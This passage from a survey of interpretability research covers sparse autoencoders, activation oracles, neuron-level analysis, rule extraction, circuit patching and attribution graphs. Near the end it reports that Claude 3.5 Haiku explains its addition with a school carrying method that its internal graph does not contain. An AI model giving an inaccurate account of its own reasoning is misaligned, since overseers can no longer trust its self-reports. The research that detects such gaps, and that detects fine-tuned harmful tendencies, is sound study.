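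This is probably because text has structure of its own. Words are rare, distinct events, and a random network passes much of that structure on, so a feature that responds to one word is easy to label whether or not the model has learned anything. Some features of trained models are too abstract to arise this way, but the average label score doesn't distinguish them from features that come straight from the text. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against specific alternatives, instead of accepting it because it looks sensible.

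*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used two harder tests. In one, the researchers built artificial activations from features they had chosen, so they knew the correct dictionary. The sparse autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations but recovered only 9% of the true features, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a dictionary is right.

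The other test used real language models. The researchers fixed part of the sparse autoencoder, such as the dictionary directions, at random values and trained the rest.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random versions can still be useful, since training can still determine when each feature is active. But learning the directions adds very little on these measures, which is a problem because the method's purpose was to find the right directions. The 9% figure is open to the objection that the artificial features may be unlike those of a language model, but the results in the table are not.

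### Describing activations in words

A dictionary gives each feature one label, which has to fit every input. Another approach trains a language model to describe particular activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, December 2025) introduced one such model, called an activation oracle. It replaces some of its own activations with activations from the model under study and answers questions about them, such as what that model is about to do. The oracle learns from activations for which the correct answer is known.

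Karvonen and colleagues checked the oracles' answers against information that they or others had fine-tuned into a model, such as facts about invented people or a tendency to give harmful advice. The oracles could recover this information when the input text didn't mention it, although they hadn't been trained on activations from fine-tuned models. On four tasks, the best oracles did at least as well as other methods that look inside the model. On three of those tasks, they also did at least as well as every other method tested, including questioning the model directly.

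Planted information is a strong check because a correct answer can't come from the text alone. Many earlier tests lacked this safeguard. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues showed in *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) that a language model could do well on popular benchmarks for such descriptions without seeing any activations. In controlled experiments, the descriptions often reflected information in the describing model instead of the model under study. For example, if the input mentions the Colosseum, the describing model can write "Rome" without getting it from the activations. A proper test needs a case in which the two models contain different information.

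Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (2026) use a different check, which requires no known answers. One language model turns an activation vector into a description, and a second turns the description back into activations. Training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. The description therefore has to carry information about the activations, but it needn't be literally true. If both models used "blue" as a code for France, the text could be misleading even with a perfect reconstruction. Starting from a model that already writes ordinary English makes such codes less likely. But a description can still add a plausible detail that the second model ignores, so individual statements need checking, for example by changing the activations and observing the output.

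### The dispute over single neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that dictionaries and describers were largely solving the wrong problem, because most individual neurons were interpretable after all. Neurons here are the hidden units in a transformer's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers.

Cammarata first argues that the confusing units in InceptionV1's late layers come from flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. With ordinary design improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. Cammarata, who helped to find the original example of superposition in 2019, also withdraws it. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. A hidden car feature would require a later neuron to read the combination,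 and Cammarata now points out that none does.

For language models, Cammarata proposes that neurons grow by "recursive generalization". One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A person who saw only the final list of inputs might call them unrelated. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the strongly positive or strongly negative side of a neuron) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata concedes that these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

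That concession matters because someone who looks long enough can find a common theme in almost any set of inputs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, by testing whether descriptions predict how neurons behave. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and then describe it. Given only the description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also predict the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Random text is an easy comparison, though, since for a Colorado neuron the model only has to tell passages about Colorado from passages on other subjects. The second result is better evidence because it depends on how strongly the neuron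 responds to each word and on the effect of that response.

Tigges and colleagues also found that ablating the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This supports their decision to focus on strong activations, which are much easier to describe. But as with dictionaries, a small percentage increase in loss can mean a considerable loss of ability. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

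Researchers outside Goodfire have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found in January that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled.

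In practice, neurons have much the same limits as dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than a keyword search. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Using neurons doesn't require training a second model, so there is no reconstruction error and no dictionary that changes from run to run.

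Both sides may be right about superposition, in different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where it is needed much more, but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If so, dictionaries may still be needed for the residual stream, where many researchers use them, even if the neurons are legible.

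The essay's critics mostly object to its wider conclusions. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an *MIT Technology Review* report on the dispute. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier, though he had written in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that the field's success stories were increasing fast. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

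The criticism that the essay was a hunch was stronger in October than it is now, because the experiments from Goodfire and from Shone and Dunlap appeared in November. Hilton's figure is harder to answer, but it doesn't contradict Cammarata's 90%, because Hilton is asking how much of a model's working anyone can explain, while Cammarata is counting neurons with a recognisable job. Even when every hidden unit has a clear job, as in networks A and B, those jobs don't determine what the network outputs. In a large model, thousands of neurons may contribute to one answer, and Cammarata agrees that how much their combinations matter is still an open question.

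## Can a network be summarised by rules?

A short rule can describe what networks A and B each compute, which the jobs of their hidden units don't determine. A outputs 1 if both inputs are on, and B outputs 1 if at least one is on. Researchers have tried to extract such rules from trained networks since the 1990s. Some treat the network as a black box and fit a decision tree or a list of if-then rules to its outputs. Others derive rules for the individual units and combine them.

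### Imitating the network or translating its units

A surrogate is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree as a surrogate. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of questions about the input. Each question splits the available examples, so a program that learns only from existing data soon has too few for each branch. After ten yes-or-no questions, 1,000 examples leave about one per branch. TREPAN instead generates new inputs that would reach the branch and labels them with the network's answers. Its questions can take the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", which suits the small networks well because A requires at least two of its two inputs to be on, and B requires at least one.

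Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, worked from the units instead, in networks with several hidden layers. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a small tree that predicts the network's answer from the last hidden layer. This gives conditions such as "h2 is above 0.5".
2. For each condition, fit another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds, and repeat this down to the inputs.
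3. Substitute the lower rules into the higher ones and remove redundant conditions.

For network A, this gives "output 1 if h2 is above 0.5" and then "h2 is above 0.5 if x1 and x2 are on". For network B, it gives "output 1 if h1 is above 0.5" and then "h1 is above 0.5 if x1 or x2 is on". Both results are correct, but the rule for B omits h2, which the network subtracts from h1. Without that subtraction, its output for (1,1) would be 2. Even rules built from the units can therefore leave out part of the computation.

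The rules also grow quickly with depth. If each condition expands into three conditions in the layer below, one condition becomes about 59,000 after ten layers. Gilpin and colleagues note that DeepRED's trees closely approximate the original network but can be very large, and that the time and memory the method needs limit the networks it can handle.

### Fidelity

The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity:

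fidelity = inputs on which the surrogate and the network agree / inputs tested

The same rule can imitate two networks fairly well even though they compute different things. The rule "answer 1 if x1 is on" matches network A on every input except (1,0) and network B on every input except (0,1), so its fidelity to each is 75%. Yet A and B match each other on only two of the four inputs.

Fidelity also depends on which inputs the tester uses. Suppose that (0,0) and (1,1) each make up 49% of the data, and (0,1) and (1,0) each make up 1%. The rule then has 99% fidelity to both networks, even though both depend on x2 and the rule ignores it. If x2 were an applicant's sex, an auditor who relied on the rule would wrongly conclude that sex played no part in the decision.

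Even perfect fidelity doesn't show that a surrogate follows the same steps as the network. A tree for network A might check x1 first and check x2 only if x1 is on, whereas the network always adds the two inputs and subtracts 1.

### Rules with a guarantee

A rule can also cover only some of the inputs but be right about all of them. A formal explanation, or abductive explanation, is a set of input values that guarantees the network's answer, whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be dropped. If S is the set, then:

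for every input x′ that has the same values as x on S, answer(x′) = answer(x)

*Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes such a set as a rule and notes that one input can have several. The table lists all of them for the small networks.

| Input | Network A: answer | Values that guarantee it | Network B: answer | Values that guarantee it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | x1 = 0 alone, or x2 = 0 alone | 0 | x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 |
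| (0,1) | 0 | x1 = 0 | 1 | x2 = 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | x2 = 0 | 1 | x1 = 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 | 1 | x1 = 1 alone, or x2 = 1 alone |

The two networks' formal explanations differ for every input, including (1,1), where integrated gradients and Shapley values with a baseline of (0,0) gave both networks the same scores. An explanation such as "x1" is also unambiguous, because by definition it means that x1 is enough to determine the answer. But formal explanations depend only on a network's answers, so any network that computes "both on" has the same ones as A.

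Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, showed how to find these sets for neural networks. They translate the network into constraints for a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a list of constraints or proves that there are none. Each ReLU unit becomes a choice between two cases, active (a positive weighted sum) and inactive. The search then goes through the inputs one at a time:

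1. Start with every input fixed at its actual value.
2. Free one input and ask the solver for a case in which the answer changes.
3. If there is no such case, leave the input free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat with the next input.

For network B at (1,1), freeing x1 can't change the answer, because x2 is still on. Freeing x2 as well allows (0,0), which changes the answer, so x2 must stay fixed and the explanation is "x2 = 1". If the search starts with x2, it returns "x1 = 1". For network A, freeing either input can change the answer, so both must stay fixed.

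The order in which the search tests inputs can also affect the size of the set it finds. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which x2 and x3 together guarantee the answer and neither can be dropped, although x1 alone would have been enough. Finding the smallest possible set is harder. Ignatiev and colleagues' method can need exponentially many calls to the solver, while the simple search needs one per input.

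Each call can also take a long time, since a network with n ReLU units has up to 2^n combinations of active and inactive units. Many programs therefore calculate bounds instead of checking every combination. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that assigns the input (0,1,1) to class 2. If the last two inputs stay fixed and the first varies from 0 to 1, the score for class 2 lies between 46 and 55 and the score for class 1 between 15 and 22. Class 2 always scores higher, so the last two inputs are sufficient to determine the prediction.

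Bounds can be too loose to prove a true statement. In network B, when x2 is fixed at 1 and x1 varies from 0 to 1, h1 lies between 1 and 2, and h2 between 0 and 1. Treating the two ranges as independent gives an output range of 0 to 2, though the output is always 1. A program that uses such bounds would keep x1 in the explanation unnecessarily, but the guarantee would still hold.

### What the guarantee covers

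Ignatiev and colleagues' original guarantee covers every possible value of the free inputs, but most work on images covers only small changes to them. Boumazouza and colleagues let each free pixel vary by up to 5% of the brightness range for handwritten digits and 1% for traffic signs. A larger change, such as turning a free pixel from black to white, could still change the answer. The choice of limit matters a great deal, because with a limit of zero no pixel could change and the empty set would count as an explanation of every picture.

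Within the limit, the guarantee covers every combination of changes, including many that would never occur in a photograph. Under Madsen and colleagues' definition of faithfulness, the explanation meets the agreement requirement but not necessarily the validity requirement. It may therefore include pixels that matter only for unnatural pictures.

Fixing inputs at exact values also makes the rules narrow. Suppose that network B's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1 and that its answer is 1 when the output is above 0.5. The explanation "x1 = 1" doesn't cover x1 = 0.9, though the answer would be the same. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, allow explanations that relate inputs to one another. To make the search easier, they can require hidden units to stay active or inactive, as they are for the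 input being explained, and add this as a condition of the rule. At (1,1), both of network B's units are active, and while they stay active the output is (x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1. The rule is then "answer 1 if x1 + x2 is above 1". This covers half of all possible inputs, but it misses those with a sum between 0.5 and 1, for which the answer is also 1.

For networks that predict heart attack risk, Kolárik and colleagues found that holding all the units made explanations broader, though it might be expected to make them narrower. Every explanation they computed by a guided search of the whole network lay inside the one they computed with all units held. The drawback is that the formulas can take up megabytes, compared with kilobytes for simple lists of fixed inputs, so even when they are provably correct, people need pictures or other summaries to make sense of them.

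### Anchors

Anchors, a 2018 method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also devised LIME, replaces proof with sampling. It looks for a short rule such that, among sampled inputs that match the rule, the network nearly always gives the same answer:

share of matching samples with the same answer ≥ 0.95

The threshold is adjustable. If 98% of the samples with x1 on also have x2 on, "x1 is on" passes as an explanation of why network A outputs 1, even though x1 alone isn't enough to produce that output.

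Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to check Anchors' rules for boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees. For a model that classified animals, Anchors explained the prediction for a pit viper with the rule that an animal without hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the same dataset fits this rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The solver's rule required no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. On two of the five datasets, more than 99% of Anchors' rules failed for at least one possible input, and on two others more than 80% did.

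Bassan and colleagues found similar problems in neural networks, even when they allowed only limited changes to the free pixels. The sets of pixels that Anchors chose were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits, 17% of traffic signs and 3% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. But Anchors took about half a second per digit, while Bassan and colleagues' verified method took two minutes.

These tests count a rule as wrong if it has a single exception, but Anchors allows exceptions by design. The results show that its rules do not always hold, but not how often they fail on ordinary inputs, which matters more to someone who wants a rule of thumb.

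### How large a network can be

Recent methods save time by testing many inputs together or by simplifying the network. Inputs that can each be freed alone cannot always be freed together. In network B at (1,1), for example, either input can be freed, but not both. Boumazouza and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of pixels before freeing it. For one traffic-sign network, their method found explanations of 322 pixels on average in about 7 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VeriX+, the leading earlier method. Bassan and colleagues merge hidden units that behave alike, so that any guarantee for the smaller network also holds for the original. This reduced computing time by 36% to 56%.

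*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses the largest network among these studies, with 17.2 million parameters and about 230,000 ReLU units. The network had been trained to resist small changes to its input, which generally makes proofs easier, but one explanation for a CIFAR-10 photograph still took more than seven hours under the standard definition. Explanations for handwritten digits contained an average of 452 of the 784 pixels, all included because the verifier ran out of time, not because it had found cases in which they mattered.

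De Palma and colleagues instead keep such unresolved pixels in the explanation but let them vary in later tests, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the answer. This reduced the time for a CIFAR-10 photograph to under two hours. The explanations for digits grew slightly, to 457 pixels, but 207 now had a known effect and only about 249 were unresolved. The known effects are weaker evidence than they seem, because some may depend on changing the unresolved pixels too. All these averages come from only three pictures.

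Work from 2026 has extended the method to other designs, but not to larger whole networks. Boumazouza and colleagues' largest network was a compact CIFAR-10 classifier. Kolárik and colleagues reached 14 hidden layers, but with only 50 units in each. At the scale of GPT-2, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies, on 1,280 specified prompts, a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks. This required removing the model's normalisation steps and replacing some attention heads with small programs. A language model with 8 billion parameters is more than 400 times as large as De Palma and colleagues' network, so formal explanations of entire language models are still far off.

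### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argued that a surrogate that matched the original model perfectly could replace it, and that any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. A surrogate with 90% fidelity disagrees with the model on one input in ten, and the person affected by a decision can't tell whether their case is one of these. For decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment, Rudin therefore wants models that people can follow directly.

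Rudin also disputes the common belief that this would make decisions less accurate. For example, a list of three rules predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that may use more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. More generally, Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well, and that a large enough set of good models probably includes a simple one.

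The dilemma is convincing for someone who needs to know why the network made a particular decision. It is weaker for a developer looking for common mistakes, who can use a surrogate that usually matches the network. This reasoning is close to Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Formal explanations partly avoid the dilemma because they can be exactly right about one decision without reproducing the whole network, but so far they have done this only for small networks.

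Simple models don't always help people either. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Participants predicted the model's output better when the model was transparent and used few factors. But those who saw its inner workings were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

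The accuracy argument is also strongest for tables of meaningful factors, such as age and previous offences. No one has found a short list of rules that can recognise photographs or write computer code. Rudin accepts that such tasks may need neural networks, but wants researchers to design them to be interpretable.

### Networks designed to be interpretable

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts that people have chosen and then calculates its answer from those concepts alone. Koh and colleagues, who introduced the design in 2020, applied it to X-rays of arthritic knees. The network estimates features such as bone spurs and uses them to grade the disease. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see how the grade changes. Networks A and B already have this form, with "number of inputs on" and "both inputs on" as their concepts. The formulas h2 and h1 −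 h2 show how each network uses them.

A trained bottleneck can carry more information than its labels suggest, a problem known as leakage. For example, the value for "bone spurs" might be 0.02 for one patient and 0.04 for another. Both values mean there are probably no bone spurs, but the rest of the network could use the difference as a signal of something else, such as which hospital took the X-ray. Mahinpei and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that this can happen even when the part that predicts concepts is trained without regard to the final task. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes these small differences, but discards legitimate uncertainty and can lower accuracy.

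Another approach simplifies the network's connections instead of naming the concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are 0, so each unit has only a few connections. The parts responsible for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark, were small enough for people to follow. But the models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, which currently rules out the method for leading models.

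Madsen and colleagues' Steerling-8B costs far less. Its 8 billion parameters make it much larger than earlier models of this kind. To obtain enough labelled concepts, Guide Labs built a system that extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and then labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them. A concept module sits between the transformer and the final step that scores each possible token. Since each concept adds its own contribution to that score, the total divides exactly into parts:

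score of a token = sum of the contributions of the named concepts + contribution of everything else

The last term is necessary because no list of concepts covers everything in a text. It also reduces the need for leakage, since it can carry information that has no label, but its part of the score has no explanation in words.

To measure how the concept module affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without it, using amounts of computing power that ranged over a factor of about 1,000. Models with the module performed slightly worse for the same computing power, but the difference didn't grow with scale. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The comparison with and without the module is better evidence of how much interpretability reduces performance, because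 the benchmark gap also reflects the other models' additional training.

Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately, and their outputs depended more on the concepts and less on the unexplained remainder. This is encouraging because it suggests that interpretability need not become harder as models improve, although the leading models use far more computing power than any in the study. But the exact division into concepts covers only the last step, from concepts to tokens. The transformer that predicts the concepts is still a network of billions of weights, and the concept scores don't show how it predicts them.

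## Can the steps of a computation be traced inside the network?

Circuit analysis tries to trace a computation through the network's parts. A circuit consists of nodes, such as attention heads, MLP layers or single units, and edges, which carry one node's output to another. Barez and colleagues liken this approach to work from the 1990s that described the internal mechanisms of recurrent networks as finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states.

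### Finding a circuit by patching

A typical search has five steps:

1. Choose a task that the model does well, and pair each input with a contrasting one.
2. Choose a number that measures the behaviour, usually the difference between the output values for the two inputs' correct answers.
3. Patch one component at a time with its activation from the contrasting input, and record how much the number changes.
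4. Keep the components with the largest effects.
5. Patch everything else at once. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is enough to produce it.

The most studied task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The contrasting input partly defines the task. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that if this input replaces a name with a random one, the search is for whatever makes the model rank "Mary" above a random name, which isn't quite the same as whatever makes it output "Mary".

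In the small networks, we can copy activations from the input (1,0) into a run on (1,1):

| Copied from (1,0) | h1 | h2 | Network A: h2 | Network B: h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In network A, only h2 matters, so the circuit for "both on" is h2 with its connections. Network B answers 1 on both (1,1) and (1,0), so comparing its answers does not show how it computes them. The network subtracts one hidden unit from the other. Going from (1,1) to (1,0) lowers both units by 1, so the changes cancel, but copying h1 alone changes the output to 0. Patching reveals this subtraction, which DeepRED's rule for network B left out.

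Mueller and colleagues cite several studies that favour this kind of patching because it gives components only values that occur on real inputs. But like zero ablation, it can create unnatural combinations of values, such as h1 = 1 with h2 = 1 in the table.

Testing every edge this way takes a separate run for each, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

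effect of patching a component ≈ (activation on contrasting input − activation on original input) × gradient of the measured number

Like the plain gradient for inputs, this fails where the function is flat. A more accurate version averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, as integrated gradients do. Another approach trains a mask, a set of numbers controlling how much of each edge is kept, to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible.

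### How much of the behaviour a circuit recovers

The usual test of a circuit compares the measured number m in three cases: the whole model, the model with everything outside the circuit patched, and the model with everything patched (the "empty circuit").

recovered share = [m(circuit) − m(empty)] / [m(whole model) − m(empty)]

A value of 1 means the circuit behaves like the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the empty circuit. The result depends heavily on what replaces the missing parts. The table shows this for network B on the input (1,1), where the whole network outputs 1.

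| Values for units outside the circuit | Output of empty circuit | Share recovered by h1 alone | Share recovered by h2 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the input (0,0) | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Average over all four inputs | 0.75 | 4 | −3 |
| From the input (1,0) | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |

The last row is undefined because network B gives the same output for both inputs, so there is no difference to recover. For network A, h2 alone recovers exactly 1 in all three cases because no other unit affects the output.

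The table also shows that a circuit can recover more than 1. h1 alone does so because nothing is subtracted from it. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers have used such scores both to find the parts that help a model do well and to find all the parts that affect its behaviour, including those that hinder it. They therefore propose two measures. The circuit performance ratio averages the recovered share over circuits of many sizes, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance averages how far the share is from 1, so 0 is best. The distance is the better measure for an explanation, since a circuit that outperforms the model has left out something the model does.

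MIB, a benchmark with four tasks and four language models of up to 8 billion parameters, uses these measures. It also includes a model trained to carry out the Mary and John task with a circuit known in advance. For this model, the score is the chance that a method ranks a true edge above a false one, so guessing gives about 0.5.

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 small (low is good) | Distance, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (low is good) | Known circuit (high is good) |
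|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, contrasting inputs | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, gradient averaged over steps between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Trained mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |

The poor results for patching each edge are surprising, because the other edge-scoring methods in the table only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run it on too few examples because it is so slow. Patching also measures each edge alone, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together.

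On GPT-2 small, circuits found by patching in average activations did much worse at recovering the model's performance than circuits found by patching in activations from contrasting inputs. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the test also patches in activations from contrasting inputs, which favours circuits found in the same way. But average activations were slightly better at finding the known circuit in an artificial model. This suggests that a method that recovers much more performance doesn't necessarily identify the true circuit better, although this was tested on only one such model.

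Three teams later submitted eight methods to an open competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports two approaches that worked well. One averages the edge scores of several methods. On the Mary and John task, this raised the best performance ratio from 2.30 to 2.43 for GPT-2 small and from 1.63 to 1.88 for Qwen. The other repeatedly resamples the examples and discards edges that help in some samples and hurt in others. This second approach had some of the lowest distances, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1 8B its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for ordinary attribution patching.

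The new methods score better on the benchmark, but this is limited evidence that they give better explanations. A performance ratio of 2.43 means the circuits favored the right answer more than twice as strongly, on average, as the model did. The results also include no scores for the new methods on the model with the known circuit.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

A circuit shows where in a network a computation happens. To find out what the circuit computes, researchers write down an algorithm with named variables and test whether parts of the network play the same roles as those variables. If they do, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. To test this on a pair of inputs, researchers run the algorithm and the network on the first input, but set one variable and the corresponding activations to their values on the second. The score is the share of pairs for which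 the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with the addition method taught in school, in which one variable records whether to carry a 1. The variable is 1 for 17 + 25, because the units add up to 12, and 0 for 30 + 47. Swapping that 0 into the first sum makes the algorithm answer 32 instead of 42. If some part of a language model holds the same variable, patching that part should also make the model answer 32.

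Network B matches the algorithm "count the inputs that are on, then answer 1 if the count is at least 1" only if h1 and h2 together stand for the count. Swapping h1's value from (1,0) into (1,1) shows why h1 alone, the natural guess, isn't enough. The swap changes the count from 2 to 1, so the algorithm still answers 1, but the network answers 0 because h2 hasn't changed.

Mueller and colleagues tested an algorithm for easy multiple-choice science questions that first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. At the best layer, swapping the position produced the predicted answer in up to 88% of cases for Gemma-2 2B and 84% for Llama 3.1 8B. Swapping the carry variable in arithmetic did so in at most 44% and 65% of cases, respectively. The most successful method overall used the algorithm to help learn its directions. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better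 than single units.

A low score may mean that the method failed to find the variable or that the model doesn't add in this way. An approach that doesn't require an algorithm in advance gives some evidence for the second explanation.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for diagramming the steps a model takes to produce one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

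The first step is to train a replacement for the model's MLP layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP layers' outputs instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token.

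For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original for only 50% of test passages, which excluded tokens that the original predicted easily. The second step corrects the replacement's errors for one prompt at a time. If an MLP layer adds 1.2 to some number in the residual stream and the features add only 0.9, an error term supplies the missing 0.3. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original run and keeps them fixed. The error terms guarantee that the output exactly matches the original model's, so the match is no evidence that the replacement's steps are right.

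The third step draws the graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

strength of an edge = activation of the first feature × weight from the first to the second

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so a program removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The smaller graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

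The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to test it on the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in Haiku itself, the Texas features weakened, but those for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

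Graphs can also reveal steps that researchers did not expect. Given a first line of a poem ending in "grab it", Haiku wrote a second ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began, although they had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" affected the last word only when they did so at the line break. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they studied.

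### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 shows parallel paths. On the path for the last digits, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to features for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the numbers' rough sizes to produce a sum of around 92. The last layers combine the two results to give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

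The feature for the pair of digits is necessary because one unit can't recognise a sum directly. Suppose that a unit adds up one number for the first digit and another for the second, and is active when the total is positive. For any such unit:

total(1 + 4) + total(2 + 3) = total(1 + 3) + total(2 + 4)

Both sides add the same four numbers, so they are equal. If the unit is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one total on the right must be positive too, and the unit would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6. Recognising "sum is 5" therefore requires an intermediate step, for much the same reason that a single unit can't compute "exactly one on".

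Suppressing features in Haiku confirmed that the paths are largely separate. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the rough sizes didn't affect the last-digit path. The details didn't always fit, though. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

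When asked how it reached 95, Haiku describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The graph has no such carrying step, so this explanation doesn't describe what the network did. The low scores for the carry variable in MIB are consistent with this finding, though they come from different models.

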